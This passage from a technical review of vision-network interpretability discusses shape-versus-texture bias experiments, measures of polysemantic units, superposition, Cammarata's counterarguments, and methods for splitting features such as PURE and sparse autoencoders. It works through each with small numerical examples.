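The shape score also has problems, because it compares edges at the same positions. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a whole photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the score, although the object is unchanged. The texture score cannot exceed 1, so it would not reflect any fine detail that the borders between shuffled tiles add.

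The borders between the shuffled tiles lower accuracy considerably, but they don't explain the whole loss. Burgert and colleagues measured their effect by drawing the same lines on intact photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the lines alone and 6.9% with shuffled tiles.

The six-by-six shuffle also disrupts more than local shape. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel patches in a shuffled image lie within a single tile, and the rest contain a seam. Even a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, which cannot use their arrangement, would receive mostly broken patches. The shuffle would also break up any texture with elements of about that size, so some of the reliance attributed to local shape could be reliance on coarse texture.

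Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several strong cues, so a network could lose one and still classify them correctly. This may partly explain why the texture filter reduced accuracy less on these photographs than on the whole of ImageNet, although distinguishing 16 categories is also easier than distinguishing 1,000.

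Jiang and colleagues tried to match the strength of the changes. They used Gaussian blur to reduce texture and a smooth warping of the image to disrupt shape, then estimated how much information about the category each setting removed:

1. They described every image by the amount of detail at several scales in 21 regions, without using a neural network.
2. They found the directions in this description that best separate the 16 categories in unaltered photographs.
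3. Along those directions, they computed $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, for unaltered and altered images.

The loss is then

$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

Jiang and colleagues found that, at equal loss, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

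This result is no more decisive than the one it challenges. Blur also weakens contours, as the table shows, so part of its effect may come from lost local shape. Warping bends contours without cutting them, so it probably leaves eyes and wheels easier to recognise than shuffling does. The matching is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the separating directions to the same 800 photographs that supply $J_{\text{original}}$, using up to 512 features per image. With so many features for so few images, some of the separation could be due to chance, in which case almost any change would lower $J$, whether or not it removed useful information.

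The two experiments reached opposite conclusions, but both are compatible with a ResNet-50 that depends heavily on local detail and less on the overall arrangement of an object. BagNets show that local detail is enough to classify most of ImageNet. The remaining dispute is largely over whether to call this detail texture or local shape, and neither blurring nor shuffling separates the two well enough to settle it.

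### Testing each cue on its own

Kim and colleagues avoid both conflict and suppression by showing networks one cue at a time. For shape, they use white contours on a black background. For texture, they cut patches from inside an object and rearrange them. They score each cue by the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

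where $r_i$ is the rank for image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The last column gives the same networks' shape bias on the conflict images.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.239 | 0.801 | 6.2% |
| AlexNet | 0.362 | 0.565 | 26.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 11.3% |
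| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.563 | 0.568 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, a modern recipe | 0.831 | 0.674 | 20.5% |

The standard ResNet-50 recognises shape and texture about equally well, although it usually follows texture when they conflict. Modern training improves its recognition of both, especially shape, but hardly changes its shape bias. AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 even though it is worse at recognising shapes.

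A network that is equally sensitive to shape and texture may not rely on them equally, because the test measures what the network can do with an isolated cue, not how much it uses that cue in a photograph that contains both. Kim and colleagues used ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, so the balance between the two sensitivities also depends partly on their choice of categories.

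A contour drawing contains both local and global shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) isolates global shape using 16 square tiles painted by an image generator. The tiles form a different object in each of two arrangements, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores only if it recognises both objects, so it cannot succeed by linking the tiles to a single label. With nine categories, guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time.

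BagNets scored near chance, as expected. Among 86 models, the best were transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text, and some approached human scores. Two transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy scored 23.6% and 77.8%, so ImageNet accuracy predicts this ability poorly. Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained on repainted photographs, the method that had raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. These networks were little or no better at the anagrams than conventionally trained networks, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the "shape" in the conflict images is mostly local.

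## How common are polysemantic units, and does their share grow with depth?

Olah and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, which makes a single label such as "fur" or "car" incomplete. For example, unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer seems to respond to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that no subtle common feature explains this, because feature visualisation produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

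"Polysemantic" describes an observation about a unit. Superposition is one proposed explanation for that observation, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes between them.

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly can look very different even if the unit isn't polysemantic. A unit for animals in general would respond to cats, snakes and ducks, which all fall under one broad concept. The dog-head unit in mixed4c responds to heads facing left or right, which are views of the same kind of object. Olah and colleagues use "multifaceted" for any unit that responds to several different cases, which includes both the dog-head unit and unit 55. Such a unit is polysemantic only if the cases are unrelated. If unit 55 responded only to cat faces and cat legs, most people would probably call it a cat unit.

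Polysemantic units make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### Sorting a unit's top images into groups

The oldest way to find polysemantic units is to look at each unit's feature visualisations and the photographs that activate it most. This is slow, and researchers have no fixed rule for deciding when two groups of photographs are unrelated.

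Researchers automate the judgement using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces to summarise images. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, so it tends to give similar embeddings to pictures that people would describe in similar words.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, applied this approach to all 2,048 units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier:

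1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most, and crop each to the part that contributed to the activation.
2. Compute a CLIP embedding for every crop.
3. Divide the embeddings into two clusters.
4. Subtract the average distance between crops in the same cluster from the average distance between crops in different clusters.

A large difference means the crops form two distinct groups. For most units, the clustered groups were somewhat more uniform than the full set. The improvement was larger for "a few hundred" units, suggesting they were more polysemantic. One responded to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

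A few hundred units would be very roughly 10% to 20% of the layer, but the researchers did not set a cut-off. They drew five units at random and described three of them as polysemantic. If the true share were 15%, three or more of the five would be polysemantic only about 3% of the time. Judging units individually therefore probably gives a higher share than counting the ones that stand out.

Using exactly two clusters also causes errors. Unit 1177 seemed to have three meanings, so splitting its crops into two clusters left at least one cluster mixed and barely improved the distances. By this measure, a unit with three meanings can look less polysemantic than a unit with two.

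### The SemanticLens score

SemanticLens, a tool for searching and auditing a network's units, gives each unit a polysemanticity score based on the angle between its clusters. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, begin with a measure of how similar a set of embeddings is:

$$I_{\text{clarity}}(V) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

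Here $V$ contains $n$ embeddings, and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They then divide the unit's embeddings into clusters $V^{(1)}, \dots, V^{(h)}$, add up the embeddings in each one, and compute

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - I_{\text{clarity}}\Big(\Big\{\sum_{v\in V^{(i)}} v \;\Big|\; i=1,\dots,h\Big\}\Big)$$

They always use two clusters, so there is only one pair to compare, and the score is 1 minus the cosine between the two sums.

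Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the first high for cats and the second high for cars. Four images activate a unit:

| | Embeddings | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cat cluster | (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | (1.8, 0.6) |
| Car cluster | (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.8) |

The cosine between the sums is

$$\frac{1.8\times0.6+0.6\times1.8}{\sqrt{1.8^2+0.6^2}\,\sqrt{0.6^2+1.8^2}}=\frac{2.16}{3.6}=0.6$$

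and the score is 0.4. Now suppose that another unit responds only to cats, with two embeddings at (1, 0) and two at (0.8, 0.6) because some of the cats are sitting in cars. The sums are (2, 0) and (1.6, 1.2), their cosine is 0.8, and the score is 0.2. The cat unit does not score zero, because the method divides every unit's images in two whether or not there is a real division.

The score also does not depend on cluster size, because a cosine does not depend on vector length. If the clustering isolates one stray picture among 30, that picture counts as much as the other 29 together.

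Even so, the score agrees fairly well with human judgement. More than 200 participants recruited online judged units from their example images, and their judgements correlated with the computed measures at above 0.74. This result supports using the score to measure how mixed a set of images looks, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to two features or to one that the images share.

Studies using different scores disagree about whether narrower networks are more polysemantic. By the SemanticLens score, ResNet-18, which has 512 units in its penultimate layer, is more polysemantic than wider networks. By the difference in distances, ResNet-34, which also has 512 units there, seemed less polysemantic than ResNet-101, which has 2,048. The networks differ in depth and training as well as width, and Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues leave comparisons between architectures to later work.

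### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, require more than separate clusters to call a unit polysemantic. They study units in layer3 and layer4, the last two of ResNet-50's four groups of blocks. For each unit, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most and compute their CLIP embeddings. They divide the embeddings into two, three, four and five clusters, keep the division with the clearest separation, and calculate three scores.

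**Separation (S).** For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance from the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. The patch scores

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and S is the average over all patches. A patch with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6.

**Agreement with labels (Q)** measures how much the clusters reveal about the images' category labels, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a perfect match). If one cluster contains only tabby cats and the other only sports cars, Q is 1. If one contains five breeds of dog and the other five types of car, all in equal numbers, Q is only 0.46, even though the clusters still separate dogs from cars completely.

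**Nameability (D)** measures how much better one text fits a cluster than any other. For each cluster, Gupta and Kumar average the embeddings and compare the result with 1,602 short texts, made from 200 category names and 67 general concepts. D is the best match's similarity minus the second best's, averaged over the clusters. D does not compare the clusters with one another, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" could score as well as one for dogs and one for cars.

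All three scores can be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore recalculate each one 20 times on scrambled data and express the real score as a number of standard deviations, $z$, above the scrambled average. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts this to a number between 0 and 1, with chance at 0.5. The index is the product

$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

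where the hats mark the converted scores. A unit at chance on all three would score 0.125, and a unit must do well on all three to approach 1.

The table shows how well each measure separates real units from scrambled data. A value of 1 means every real unit scores higher, and 0.5 means no separation.

| | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| S alone | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Q alone | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| D alone | 0.820 | 0.874 |
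| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |

The chance level for S is doubtful. Gupta and Kumar describe scrambling the embeddings by rotating them, but a rotation leaves every distance between points unchanged. The rotated clusters should be exactly as distinct as the originals, so a near-perfect separation is hard to explain.

The figure of 0.987 means that the top patches of nearly all layer4 units form more orderly groups than scrambled data does. A unit could pass that test without being polysemantic, such as a dog unit whose patches show two breeds. The index is therefore more useful for ranking units than for counting polysemantic ones. For example, channel 1680, whose patches divide almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage, ranks high, while channel 1721, which responds consistently to dog faces, scores lower.

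To test whether the clusters reflect what activates a unit, Gupta and Kumar edited images for ten high-scoring layer4 units. When they replaced the patch that activated the unit most with another from the same cluster, activation rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range. When they inserted a patch from the unit's other cluster instead, activation fell significantly. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But the fall fits poorly with polysemanticity, because a unit that responds strongly to both features should stay active when one replaces the other. The rest of the image may also affect activation, since a car front pasted into a picture of a cat lacks its usual surroundings.

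### Does the share grow with depth?

There is little direct evidence that the share of polysemantic units grows with depth. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it does in InceptionV1, but they give no counts. Olah, a co-author, had worked on the hand survey of the network's early layers, so the statement is probably based on extensive inspection. It fits the visualisations described earlier, in which units that respond to several unrelated things are noticeable in mixed4e.

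Gorton found polysemantic units even in the first five layers and separated some of them into simpler features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls finding almost no interpretable units in InceptionV1's last layer, but reports that 99% to 100% became easy to interpret after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If so, depth alone does not determine the share of polysemantic units.

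In ResNet-50, Gupta and Kumar found higher index values in layer4 than in layer3, with the median layer4 unit scoring above three-quarters of layer3 units. The highest-scoring layer3 units tended to respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur and latticework, while the highest-scoring layer4 units tended to respond to objects and their parts, such as dog faces and car wheels.

The index could rise between these layers even if the share of polysemantic units stayed the same. Q depends on category labels, and most of the texts used for D are category names. Suppose a layer3 unit responds to both stripes and latticework. Each pattern occurs in many categories, so Q would be low even if the two patterns were unrelated. A layer4 unit that responds to dogs and cars would match the labels much better. The comparison also covers only the second half of the network, so it cannot show whether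 the index rises steadily from the first layer.

A unit can be hard to describe without being polysemantic, so the low ratings that people gave to descriptions of early ResNet-50 units in Bai and colleagues' study do not necessarily mean that those units are polysemantic.

### What human tests measure

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, measure how interpretable a unit is by averaging the similarity between every pair of the five images that activate it most, without dividing the images into clusters. Suppose two images of cats, or two of cars, have a similarity of 0.9, and an image of a cat and one of a car have a similarity of 0.1. A unit whose top five images all show cats would score 0.9. A unit with three cats and two cars would score 0.42, because only four of the ten pairs match.

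The main version of this index measures how similar two images are by comparing the activations they produce in several layers of another trained network. To check this measure against human judgement, Klindt and colleagues used it to simulate the choices people made in an earlier experiment. For the first two of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, the simulation predicted those choices with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in the later groups, so the researchers used only the first group for the rest of their analysis. The index is therefore least reliable in the later layers, where polysemantic units are supposed to be most common.

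The human choices came from a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. In their earlier experiments, people predicted a unit's response from reference images, and the 2023 study extended this task to nine vision models of different sizes. Units were no easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on larger datasets, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet.

This result is about how predictable units are, which is related to polysemanticity but not the same. A polysemantic unit can be easy or hard to predict, depending on which of its meanings appear in the reference images. If the reference images for unit 55 included both cats and cars, a participant could match a new car to the cars and answer correctly, but might get it wrong if they showed only cats.

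### Why there is no single percentage

All of these scores are continuous, so the number of polysemantic units depends on the researcher's cut-off. The ranking of units is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per unit instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. With ten patches, the correlation was about 0.21. Replacing the text encoder used for D also produced scores that had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the originals.

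The count also depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes. Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for cars and 6 for cats. If the dataset contains enough cars, the unit's 100 strongest activations will all come from cars, and it will look like a pure car detector. Elhage and colleagues found units like this in small artificial networks, where the strongest activations came from one main feature and the weaker ones from a mixture. They note that researchers have seen the same pattern in language models. Methods that use only the top images will miss these units. Including every weak activation would count too many units as polysemantic, because almost any unit responds slightly to many unrelated things.

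Researchers can also define polysemanticity by a unit's effect on the output instead of by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, did this for language models and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their units is active for a question about the author of a Gospel and for another about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the unit adds the name "John" to the output.

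Deciding what counts as one concept is harder still, and is now disputed even for unit 55, the standard example of a polysemantic unit. *Zoom In* presents the unit as polysemantic. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata, a co-author of the paper, now argues that the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, which would give it a single meaning.

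Embeddings can hide a visual feature that different objects share. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 unit that seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate clusters, so the unit looks polysemantic. CLIP is likely to make this error because it learned from images paired with captions, which usually name the objects in a picture and rarely mention the angle of an edge.

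The error probably grows with depth. A small patch from an early layer often contains no recognisable object, so CLIP has little basis for dividing a unit's patches into groups. Patches from deep layers are larger and show more of each object, so CLIP can more easily separate them by object name, even when the unit responds to a shape the objects share. Researchers could test this by adding together the activations of two units that respond to clearly different things, once in an early layer and once in a deep one. If the score rose more for the deep pair, part of the apparent growth in polysemanticity would come from the embeddings.

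## Why do units become polysemantic, and can their features be separated?

The dispute over unit 55 affects how researchers should study a network. If the unit has a single meaning that people failed to notice, researchers can study it as it is. But if the network packs unrelated features into one unit to save space, they have to separate those features before they can interpret anything else. Superposition is the leading account of how such packing could work.

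### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, but has to store three features: dogs, cats and cars. Only two directions can be at right angles in this space, but three can sit 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{dog} = (-1,\,0), \qquad \text{cat} = (0.5,\,0.87), \qquad \text{car} = (0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The layer adds up the directions of the features in the image. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored values and that feature's direction, then applies ReLU.

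| In the image | Stored in A and B | Dog reading | Cat reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active on its own is recovered perfectly, and ReLU sets the other two readings, which are −0.5, to zero. When two features are active together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Unit A is polysemantic because it has the same positive activation for cats and for cars.

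Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Let each one be present with probability $p$, independently of the others. When two are present, two readings are wrong by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 0.5. When all three are present, they add up to 3. The average error is therefore

$$3p^2(1-p)\times 0.5 + p^3\times 3 = 1.5\,p^2(1+p)$$

The layer could instead give dogs and cats a unit each and ignore cars, for an average error of $p$. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the overlapping directions give an error of 0.004 and the separate units give 0.05. If each is present half the time, the overlapping directions give 0.56 and the separate units give 0.50, so ignoring cars is better. Features that are usually absent, which researchers call sparse, rarely interfere with each other.

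Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Wider layers have much more room because, although a layer of $n$ units has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

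These toy networks show that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks. One difference is that the toy networks can store features as negative values, while the ReLU in a convolutional layer removes them, so every feature direction has to consist of zeros and positive numbers. Overlapping features then raise each other's readings, and later layers need negative weights or constants to cancel the excess.

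A polysemantic unit isn't evidence of superposition on its own, either. In the rotated layer described earlier, both units responded to both redness and stripes, even though there were as many units as features.

### A car feature among dog units

Olah and colleagues introduced superposition in *Zoom In* with a circuit from InceptionV1. The car detector in mixed4c responds to windows above wheels and seemed to have one clear meaning. Its strongest connections to the next layer went to several units that seemed to respond mainly to dogs, although the researchers had expected to find another car detector there.

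They concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, because the network had first isolated cars and then combined them with dogs. They argued that this saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could recover which was present from the combination of active units.

The explanation requires later units to separate the car feature from the dog feature. In the toy example, a unit that detects cars has a positive weight for A and a negative one for B. In InceptionV1, a car unit would need positive weights for the dog units that carry the car feature, and negative weights for units that respond only to dogs.

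Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that nothing in the network uses the combination. If that is right, the standard example of superposition in a vision network lacks the step that would make it superposition. Cammarata also never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology site Leiphone's account of the essay, reports that the supposed dog units instead respond to a symmetrical object facing the camera, which might be a dog or a car. Their output then feeds into separate pathways for classifying cars and dogs. Cammarata's team concluded this by tracing gradients through the circuit and by ablation.

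On this account, feature visualisation caused the mistake. ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, and the network has more units that help to recognise dogs. A search for the strongest response therefore tends to settle on dog images, even when the unit responds to something more general. Feature visualisation is prone to this kind of error, but "faces the camera" is a broad description that fits many things besides dogs and cars. A direct test would be to show the units cars photographed from the front and from the side. If the account is right, the units should respond only to the front views.

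### The V-shape explanation of unit 55

Cammarata argues that unit 55 responds to a V shape, based on two changes of method. The team adjusted the penalties in feature visualisation to keep the search close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it. According to Leiphone, pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats excite the unit, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

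The fireboats are the best evidence, because they have nothing to do with either cats or cars. Wheels are also evidence, since they should not suppress a unit that detected cars in general. But *Zoom In* listed cat legs among the things that activate the unit, and it is less obvious how legs fit. Cammarata argues that the search added the whiskers and fur in the original visualisations because cats and dogs are so common in the training images.

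The Circuits researchers settled a similar question about curve detectors by showing them simple drawings. The equivalent test for unit 55 would be a plain V on a blank background. If the V activates the unit about as strongly as a cat's face does, the shape alone is enough. If it barely activates the unit, the shape may still contribute, but strong activation also requires fur, headlights or something else.

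### Did InceptionV1's design cause the mixing?

Reinterpreting two examples can't explain a whole layer of unreadable units. Cammarata attributes those in InceptionV1's last layer to architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and says weak tools made the result look worse than it was. On this view, fixing the architecture made 99% to 100% of that layer's units easy to interpret.

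DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), another Chinese press account, identifies the improved network as a ConvNeXt with a similar number of parameters, trained on the same data. ConvNeXt has residual connections, meaning that each block adds its result to its input. InceptionV1 has none, so each of its layers has to pass on everything that later layers will need. This could plausibly force late units to represent several features at once, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to show whether residual connections made the difference.

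This is Cammarata's most serious challenge to superposition as an account of InceptionV1. If a shortage of units had forced the mixing, another network with the same number of parameters should have mixed features too. A defender of superposition could reply that two networks with the same number of parameters can have different numbers of units in the last layer, and that residual connections give information another route. To rule this out, a researcher would have to match the number of units as well.

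Human tests suggest the opposite. In the 2023 experiment mentioned earlier, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a ConvNeXt was among the newer models that did no better than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). If anything, the most recent designs seemed harder to predict.

The two findings may not contradict each other. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from across each network, while Cammarata's figure is for the last layer, where InceptionV1 is at its worst. Zimmermann's study also tested how predictable units are, not whether each has a clear meaning, but its participants did not know which result anyone hoped for. A fairer comparison than either study would have participants who are also unaware of the hoped-for result judge the last layers of Cammarata's two networks.

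### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes that some units come to respond to very different things through "recursive generalisation", in which a unit starts with one feature during training and develops offshoots of it, which then develop offshoots of their own.

Leiphone gives the example of a unit that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. Its response extends to other yellow things and then, through a different association, to round things. It also extends to things found in rapeseed fields, including dogs, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might call the unit polysemantic, although every step between them makes sense.

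When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and tracked the units that were hardest to interpret, they also seemed to be starting to respond to neighbouring features. On this view, even the messy layers contain units that have generalised too far, rather than arbitrary ones.

Under recursive generalisation, two features share a unit because they are related, whereas under superposition they share it because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. A unit that responds to many kinds of car is broad, but its features don't need to be separated.

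Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. This agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' human tests, in which size made no difference to interpretability. Cammarata's small networks had one unit for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds.

A more extreme experiment cut InceptionV1's mixed3b layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No residual connection bypasses the layer, so later layers receive only what passes through those ten units. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing the ten original curve detectors, and two others responded to round shapes. If networks respond to a lack of space by packing unrelated features into the same units, this layer should have been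 full of polysemantic units.

The result is some evidence against superposition, but mixed3b is a weak place to test it because its features are common. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, while a given breed of dog appears in about one ImageNet picture in a thousand. When features were common, Elhage and colleagues' networks dropped features instead of overlapping them. A ten-unit layer that loses the angle of a curve may be doing the same. Shrinking a late layer in the same way would be a harder test of Cammarata's account, because features there are much rarer. A probe could also test whether the angle of a curve can still be read from the ten units together. If it can, the layer stores more than its units' broad labels suggest.

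Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis in an informal essay, and accepts that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes several sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the post little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Their comments are about the essay as a whole and do not address the vision experiments. DeepTech adds that superposition has its own theoretical and experimental support, which the essay does not overturn.

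The argument has mostly been about language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

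### Splitting one unit into several

Researchers have several ways to separate the features of a polysemantic unit, whatever made it polysemantic. Most use the values of other units to determine which feature is present. In the toy layer, unit A has a value of 0.5 for both cats and cars, but unit B is positive for cats and negative for cars.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, look at the rest of the unit's layer:

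1. Collect the images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, record the activations of every unit in the layer.
3. Group the images whose activations are similar.
4. Average the activations in each group to get a concept vector, a direction that stands for one feature.

Applying this method to unit A would produce one group at (0.5, 0.87) and another at (0.5, −0.87), the original directions for cats and cars. O'Mahony and colleagues found that the directions the method produced corresponded to coherent features people could understand. A researcher can choose how finely to divide the images, stopping at "dog" or continuing to particular breeds. This freedom is also a weakness, because the method can't determine how many features the unit really has.

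Whole-layer activations also include things that have no effect on the unit. Two photographs of cats, one on grass and one on a sofa, might end up in different groups because of their backgrounds. PURE avoids this by looking only at what drives the unit. Dreyer and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a unit becomes polysemantic when several circuits share it:

1. For each image that strongly activates the unit, calculate how much each unit in a lower layer contributed to the activation.
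2. Group the images by these contributions.
3. Replace the unit with several "virtual" units, one for each group.

If one virtual unit receives its input from units that detect whiskers and fur, and another from units that detect headlights and bonnets, two circuits probably meet at the original unit. Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on ResNets trained on ImageNet, using CLIP embeddings to measure how similar the images for each virtual unit were. By this measure, PURE separated the features better than clustering by activations did. However, CLIP tends to group images by the names of the objects in them, so the measure could score a split as an improvement even when the unit's objects share a shape.

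PURE could be more useful than its CLIP scores for understanding unit 55. If the unit detects a V shape, cat faces and car fronts should activate it through largely the same lower-layer units, rather than the different ones expected if it combines two unrelated features. This comparison doesn't depend on how anyone labels the images.

Virtual units describe the network without changing it. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) rewrite the network's weights. Different concepts in one channel can have different activation patterns in the previous layer, and their algorithm uses these differences to split the channel into several new ones, each of which responds to a single concept.

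A simplified case shows when such a split is safe. Let $u$ be the total input to a unit from cat features and $v$ the total from car features, ignoring the constant. The original unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$. The two new units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, which later layers add. If an image has a cat and no car, $v = 0$ and both versions give the same result. If $u = 5$ and $v = -3$, the original gives 2 but the split version gives 5, because the car inputs can no longer inhibit the response to the cat. So the split reliably preserves the original output only if the two sets of inputs are rarely active together.

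Hesse and colleagues say their algorithm handles a specific kind of polysemantic channel, so it isn't a general solution. Where it applies, it makes feature visualisation clearer because each new channel represents only one concept. Researchers can also test the split by running the altered network on ordinary images and checking whether its outputs have changed, which they can't do with a list of clusters.

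### Learning directions for a whole layer

The methods above begin with one suspicious unit. A sparse autoencoder looks for features across a whole layer, including ones that no single unit represents well. It is a small second network that rewrites the layer's activations $a$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

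Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term penalises the total activation of the features, so training favours using as few of them as possible for each input. With a larger $\lambda$, fewer features are active and the reconstruction is usually less accurate. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature in the original layer.

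Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of InceptionV1's first five layers, with between two and eight times as many features as the layer has units:

| Layer | Units | Features in the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 2,048 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 3,840 |

The autoencoders found the missing curve detectors mentioned earlier, and Gorton concluded that at least some seemingly uninterpretable units help represent interpretable features. Curves are a good test case because their angle is measurable. Researchers can check whether a new curve feature responds most at an angle between those of two known units, so the finding relies less on their impressions of a few photographs.

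Gorton chose the number of features in the table before training, so it is no evidence that InceptionV1 stores that many. An autoencoder can also learn features that the network doesn't store. In the toy layer, an image with a cat and a car is stored as (1, 0). Describing it with the cat and car directions takes a total activation of 2, while a single new feature that points along (1, 0) takes only 1. If cats and cars appear together often enough, the penalty therefore favours a "cat and car" feature, even though the layer stores the two separately.

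Leiphone reports that Cammarata found autoencoder features several times broader than the original units, and suggests that some features supposedly recovered from superposition may be produced by the autoencoder itself. That is a fair warning, but it would be hard to explain Gorton's curve features this way, because they respond to particular angles that the existing units cover poorly. A network can have interpretable units and still carry further information in their combinations, as seems to be the case for curves in mixed3b.

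### Do people find learned directions clearer?

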